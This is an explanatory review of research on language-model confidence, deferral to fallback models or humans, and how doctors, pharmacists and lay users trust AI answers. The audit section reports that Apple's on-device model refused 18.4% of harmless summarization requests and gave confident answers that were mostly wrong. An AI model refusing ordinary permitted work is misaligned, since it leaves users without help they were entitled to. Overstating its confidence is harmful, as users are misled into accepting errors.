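Readers can estimate from the published percentages where the remaining errors came from. RewardBench has ordinary comparisons of chat answers, JudgeBench has harder ones where one answer is objectively right, and in the RM-Bench pairs the worse answer is written more elaborately. The researchers applied the 0.9 threshold to RM-Bench after the fact.

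| Test | Pairs | Deferred | Accuracy, system / GPT-6 alone | Errors accepted from Jev | Errors by GPT-6 on deferred pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1,340 | 25% | 93.7% / 92.4% | about 17 | about 67 |
| JudgeBench | 270 | 65% | 92.2% / 93.0% | about 5 | about 16 |
| Two new sets, live | 570 | 74% | 90.2% / 90.2% | about 10 | about 46 |
| RM-Bench, misleading style | 1,500 | 52% | 89.1% / 90.1% | 57 | about 106 |

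In every test, most of the remaining errors came from the fallback. Confident wrong answers made up 35% of the errors on the pairs with misleading style, compared with 20% on RewardBench. Deferring more often would have helped only a little even on the pairs with misleading style. Where the system accepted Jev's answers, Jev made 57 errors, and GPT-6 would have made about 42.

The number of errors that deferral corrects depends heavily on the fallback model. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of the 75 errors that Jev made when given each pair once, and repeated the other 15. A weaker fallback may correct far fewer. Li and colleagues cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three low-priced models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors.

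One test, a true perturbation, swaps the order of the two answers, which should not affect which one is better. The swap changed Jev's choice on 95 of 1,850 pairs. In 92 of those cases, Jev's original confidence was below 0.9, so a system with that threshold would have deferred them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52% of the changed choices had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so the same threshold would not have deferred them.

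Li and colleagues found the same weakness in point estimates that Brom did. They looked for the lowest threshold that would lose at most two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. When they relied on the measured loss on the labelled pairs, the true loss exceeded two points in 40% to 50% of simulated trials, however many labels they used. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points cut this to about 5% with around 100 labels. Setting separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench cut it below 1%. In one of their actual tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback, a point estimate from a sample with only 32 JudgeBench pairs produced a threshold of 0.7, which worked on RewardBench but lost 4.8 points of accuracy on JudgeBench.

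Deferral failed when the models had to spot invented facts in general answers without reference text. Jev was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, and its AUROC was 0.498, so no confidence threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in that test, was right only 56% of the time, so it would not have been a useful fallback.

### Reasoning models that pass hard questions to people

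Deferring to a person can help even a model that rarely errs. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) gave three reasoning models 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a set of competition math problems. They used the length of a model's reasoning as a sign of likely error instead of asking for its confidence, because models tend to reason longer on problems they get wrong.

Qwen3 235B was wrong on 2.8% of the problems. Deferring the 7.5% with the longest reasoning cut the error rate among the rest to less than 1%. A person would then review about 38 problems, roughly ten of which the model had answered incorrectly. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 94% to 97% when it deferred 20% of the problems. o3 did not improve, possibly because OpenAI had optimised how long it reasons, which would make length a poorer sign of difficulty.

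These are best-case figures because Zellinger and Thomson assumed that the person is always right and left the problems unaltered. People may well struggle with the same hard problems. A typo or an irrelevant sentence might lengthen the model's reasoning on a problem it can still solve, and a false hint might shorten it on a problem it gets wrong.

Putting a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of Qwen3 made the system respond about 38% faster when Llama handled 60% of the problems, either by answering them or by sending them straight to the person. But the average accuracy of the answers the system did not defer to the person, over deferral rates from 0% to 20%, fell from 99% to 93%.

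### Does confidence add anything to difficulty?

A confidence signal may seem useful only because it tracks how hard a question is. Such a signal would add nothing if an operator could judge the difficulty by reading the question. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested for this by comparing an uncertainty signal with a simple measure of difficulty.

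Their signal was a version of semantic entropy, which turns the disagreement among a model's repeated answers, here ten per question, into a single score. If a share *p*ᵢ of the *k* answers has meaning *i*, the score is

−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ / ln *k*

It is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they all differ. With eight answers in one group and two in another, it is 0.22.

On made-up arithmetic problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors about as well as a rule based only on the number of digits and operations in the problem. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. The rule, which doesn't require running any model, had 0.839 and 0.830.

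The result was different on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Semantic entropy from Gemma 3 1B reached an AUROC of 0.871, while difficulty reached only 0.649, even though the researchers measured it by counting the steps in the official solution, which a real system would not have. Semantic entropy kept its advantage on a second sample. The AUROCs in the two results were so similar that only the comparison with difficulty distinguished them.

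Using the better signal also made the system more accurate. Gemma 3 1B answered 37.2% of the GSM8K problems correctly and Gemma 3 12B answered 48.4%. Passing the most uncertain 56% of problems to the larger model raised accuracy to 52.8%, while passing the same number at random gave 43.5%. The system was more accurate than the larger model alone because it kept some problems that only the smaller model got right. It used more computation than always calling the larger model when it generated ten answers per problem, but with five answers it used less and was at least as accurate.

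Deferral did not help on PopQA's questions about obscure facts, because neither model could answer them. The fallback shared the first model's weakness, as it did with the noisy pictures in 100 categories. A better uncertainty signal can't fix that, though an operator could still use it to decide when to send a question to a person or a search engine.

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested deferral in decision models that choose commands in the video game Doom. A rule-based program supplied the right answers for 600 recorded situations, and the system passed the least confident 30% of choices to a larger reasoning model. The gain over random deferral had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the AUROC of the first model's confidence. Calibration was a poor guide to AUROC. Clef-Flash had a better ECE than a version of Laya (0.10 versus 0.16) but a lower AUROC (0.68 versus 0.89).

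Laya's high AUROC came almost entirely from differences between types of situation. Its confidence was high for fights and doors, which it handled well, and low for exits and items, which it handled badly. Within each type, its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. An operator could probably have got much the same benefit by deferring every decision about exits.

Shuffling the options, which leaves the right command unchanged, lowered Laya's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.72. When Bailo chose the model and the deferral rate on separate games, deferral gained 13 points with the options in their usual order and 8 points with them shuffled. These gains were measured on recorded situations with unlimited time to think. In live play, no version of the system reached the level's exit.

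### Leaving the decision to the model

A developer could drop the threshold and let the model decide when to abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested this with ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt offered one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and set a penalty *λ* of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. A model should therefore answer only if its confidence is at least *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

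The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties and on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were wrong most of the time. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. Several of these models are small versions, and stronger ones have since replaced them all, so the newest models may behave differently.

The models' stated confidence was still useful when a separate program acted on it. The researchers applied the formula to that confidence and discarded every answer below the required level. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. A developer who wants a model to abstain should therefore apply the threshold in separate software instead of asking the model to apply it.

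All ten models still scored below zero, the score a system would get by deferring every question, because too many confident errors passed the threshold. Qwen3-Next, whose stated confidence averaged 94%, scored −0.37. GPT-5 nano, which averaged 51%, came within 0.004 of zero because the program discarded nearly all its wrong answers.

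## Audits of deployed models and studies of the people who use them

In most of the deferral trials, a program compared the model's confidence in each answer with a threshold. Many products have no such program. A phone app, for example, may show the model's answer directly, leaving the user to decide whether to check it.

### An on-device model that is nearly always 99% sure

Apple lets outside developers build apps on a language model of roughly 3 billion parameters that runs on the user's device, typically with no stronger model or reviewer to check its answers. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the version available to developers, which differs from the task-specific versions Apple used for its published results. They gave it 2,900 factual questions from TriviaQA and Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam, and had it state a confidence from 0 to 100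 with each answer. They also tested three open models of similar size on the same questions, and counted an answer as confident if its stated confidence was 80 or more.

| | Apple | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Factual answers both confident and wrong | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
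| False-premise questions answered confidently | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Harmless texts it refused to summarize | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries faithful to the text | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

The Apple model's mean confidence on the factual questions was 98.8%. This figure, the ECE and the share of confident errors together imply an accuracy between 29% and 32%. The model's Brier score must therefore have been about 0.7, of which roughly 0.5 was due to miscalibration. If it had stated 30% confidence on every question, it would have scored 0.21.

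An app that accepted answers with a confidence of 80 or more would have let through at least 95% of the errors, and at least 68% of the answers it accepted would have been wrong. A threshold of 99 or 100 would have to rely on the small remaining differences in confidence, but wrong answers tended to have slightly higher confidence than correct ones (AUROC 0.471, interval 0.456 to 0.485). Recalibration would lower the confidence scores to about 30%, so the app would have to reject nearly every answer.

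The measured error rate may be too high, because the grader counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference answer after some text cleanup. But even with a better grader, a nearly constant confidence wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The false-premise questions included ones about properties of things that don't exist. The model answered 76 of the 110 confidently and declined or corrected the rest. It refused only one of 150 ordinary questions, so it could decline, but it often didn't when it should have.

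Summarization was its best task. On 310 emails, news items and technical texts, it had the highest share of faithful summaries of the four models, as judged by GPT-4o mini. But it also refused 57 of the 310 harmless requests, and Apple's more permissive setting made no difference. The shares of faithful summaries and refusals add up to more than 100%, so the faithful share must either exclude refusals or count them as faithful. Either way, at most about 70% of the requests produced a faithful summary, a lower share than for Gemma or Llama.

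Pandey and colleagues tested whether the way an answer reads can reveal that it is wrong. They trained classifiers on 15 visible features, such as length, hedging and stated confidence, to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. The AUROCs were 0.55 and 0.57. The researchers call these results equivalent to chance because they had decided that anything below 0.60 would be useless in practice, but the intervals exclude 0.50. They also write that the Apple model's errors were harder to detect than any other model's, but Gemma's AUROC was slightly lower (0.54). The audit included no users, and its test covered only how answers look. Someone who knows the subject could still notice that an answer is false.

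Asking the same question five times and comparing the answers worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on grade-school math. Both scores are within the 0.70 to 0.85 range that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives for confidence signals on realistic factual questions. When an app withheld answers on which the samples disagreed, accuracy among the answers it gave rose from 43% to 83%, but it answered only 28% of the 103 test questions. It gave about 24 right answers and five wrong ones, while the model alone gave 44 right answers.

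The audit has gaps that matter to anyone repeating it. The researchers did not record which build of the model they tested, and they ran the other three models through a hosted service instead of on a device. They also never asked the same factual question in both an original and an altered form. The false-premise questions differ from the ordinary ones in subject as well as premise, so the audit shows how poor the model's confidence estimates were, but not how much a particular change to the input would worsen them.

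### How people judge a model's answers

If the interface doesn't show how confident a model is, people have to judge this from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda et al. (2024) measured how well people do so. Their 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they computed from token probabilities and hid from participants.

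The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Part of the gap may arise because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which probably made that confidence look more informative than it would on an ordinary set.

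In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People trusted answers more when the wording was more certain. They also trusted longer explanations more, although length didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the statement of certainty.

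The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its hidden confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at ranking the answers by how likely they were to be correct. Their own answers did not improve, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to find better ones. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

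In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with fixed answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could check the answers using a search tool and links. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on the uncertain words. The score for the whole answer made people less sure of their own answers but did not make them agree with the model more. Shading the words increased agreement, and scoring each step reduced searching and link-checking, apparently because people consulted the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

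People's own confidence also affects their decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 trials in which an AI prediction contradicted a participant's first answer. The 27 participants switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least sure of themselves and 36% when they had been most sure. The AI's confidence seems to have less influence in some settings. It did not strongly predict switching in the question-answering experiments of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were surer of their decisions when the AI was more certain, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Whether the AI was right had an even smaller effect on how sure they were.

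### Learning to discount an overconfident number

People who use a model every day might learn to correct for its overconfidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 participants. In each of 50 rounds, a participant saw an AI's guess about which color had the most dots in a one-second animation and the AI's confidence in that guess, then judged whether the guess was right. Each color had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue. Participants learned immediately whether their judgment was correct.

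| Confidence shown | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, in effect learning to correct for its overconfidence. In the reversed condition, 44% of participants never learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

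The set-up was unusually favorable because the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly. An ideal observer could have used that confidence to judge 97% of the answers correctly, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99. People had to learn only where to put the threshold. The Apple model's confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, so users could learn at most that answers given with 99% confidence are right about 30% of the time.

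Immediate feedback is the other favorable condition. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants had not learned which assistant to trust. They could rarely judge the advice for themselves because the questions were hard; students in a pilot test got 47% right when choosing between two options. Jones and colleagues varied the assistants' accuracy and not their stated confidence, but the need for feedback applies to both, because a person who never learns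 that a confident answer was wrong has no reason to adjust their trust.

### Trials with doctors and pharmacists

Professionals know more about the questions they face than the participants in most of these experiments did, but few trials have shown them an AI's confidence. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found only two such studies of clinicians. In one, displaying the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI conveyed high certainty.

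Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, ran a randomized trial in which 30 pharmacists checked photographs of filled prescriptions. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with an image-recognition model. Half saw only the model's advice, and half also saw a chart of its predicted probabilities. When the model wrongly approved a misfilled drug, pharmacists with the chart caught the mistake 83.3% of the time and those without it 76.7%. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the difference is 25 catches against 23, out of 30 in each group. The researchers still describe the chart as a safeguard. When the model rightly approved a drug, pharmacists with the chart accepted it less often (94.1% against 99.2%), and they made slightly fewer correct decisions overall (93.1% against 94.2%).

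Effects were larger in trials that altered the advice itself. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% without the planted errors and 73.3% with them, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 28 points lower. The trial did not vary how confident the advice sounded, so it can't separate the effect of a wrong answer from that of a confident tone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, identified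 no study that had directly tested whether confident wording makes clinicians more likely to follow bad advice.

Citations can also signal confidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an answer and sources from a system built on Llama 4 Scout. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the system's help, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

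The danger was mostly in cases where the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. In those cases, physicians kept their own answer 23 of 25 times when they judged that none of the sources supported the system's answer, but only eight of 23 times when they thought a source did. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, and physicians whom the answer had already persuaded may have read the sources more generously.

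### What happens at work

People in experiments like these see far more errors than they would with most working tools. The pharmacists' image model was 98.5% accurate, but the researchers selected cases that lowered its accuracy to 79%, because the trial would otherwise have needed too many checks. Pharmacists tire of repetitive checks, and someone who meets an error once in 65 cases may stop looking for them. But clinicians at work usually know more about a patient than a written case contains, and their mistakes harm patients. Acceptance rates measured in the laboratory could therefore be lower or higher than those in practice.

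In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 visits to 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2024. A language model had advised the clinician in each visit. The advice was actively harmful in 115 visits, a lower rate than in trials with planted errors, but more than half of those harmful recommendations (67) appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, which may overlap with the 115, the final notes fully removed a risk that had been present in the clinician's first draft.

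*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' cases for specialists, found evidence to the contrary. A classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's material from the notes of those who had not, which suggests that physicians weren't copying it wholesale. But this test could easily miss physicians occasionally adopting a wrong suggestion. Neither set of results relates what clinicians accepted to the model's confidence, so they don't show whether displaying a lower confidence would have prompted anyone to check.
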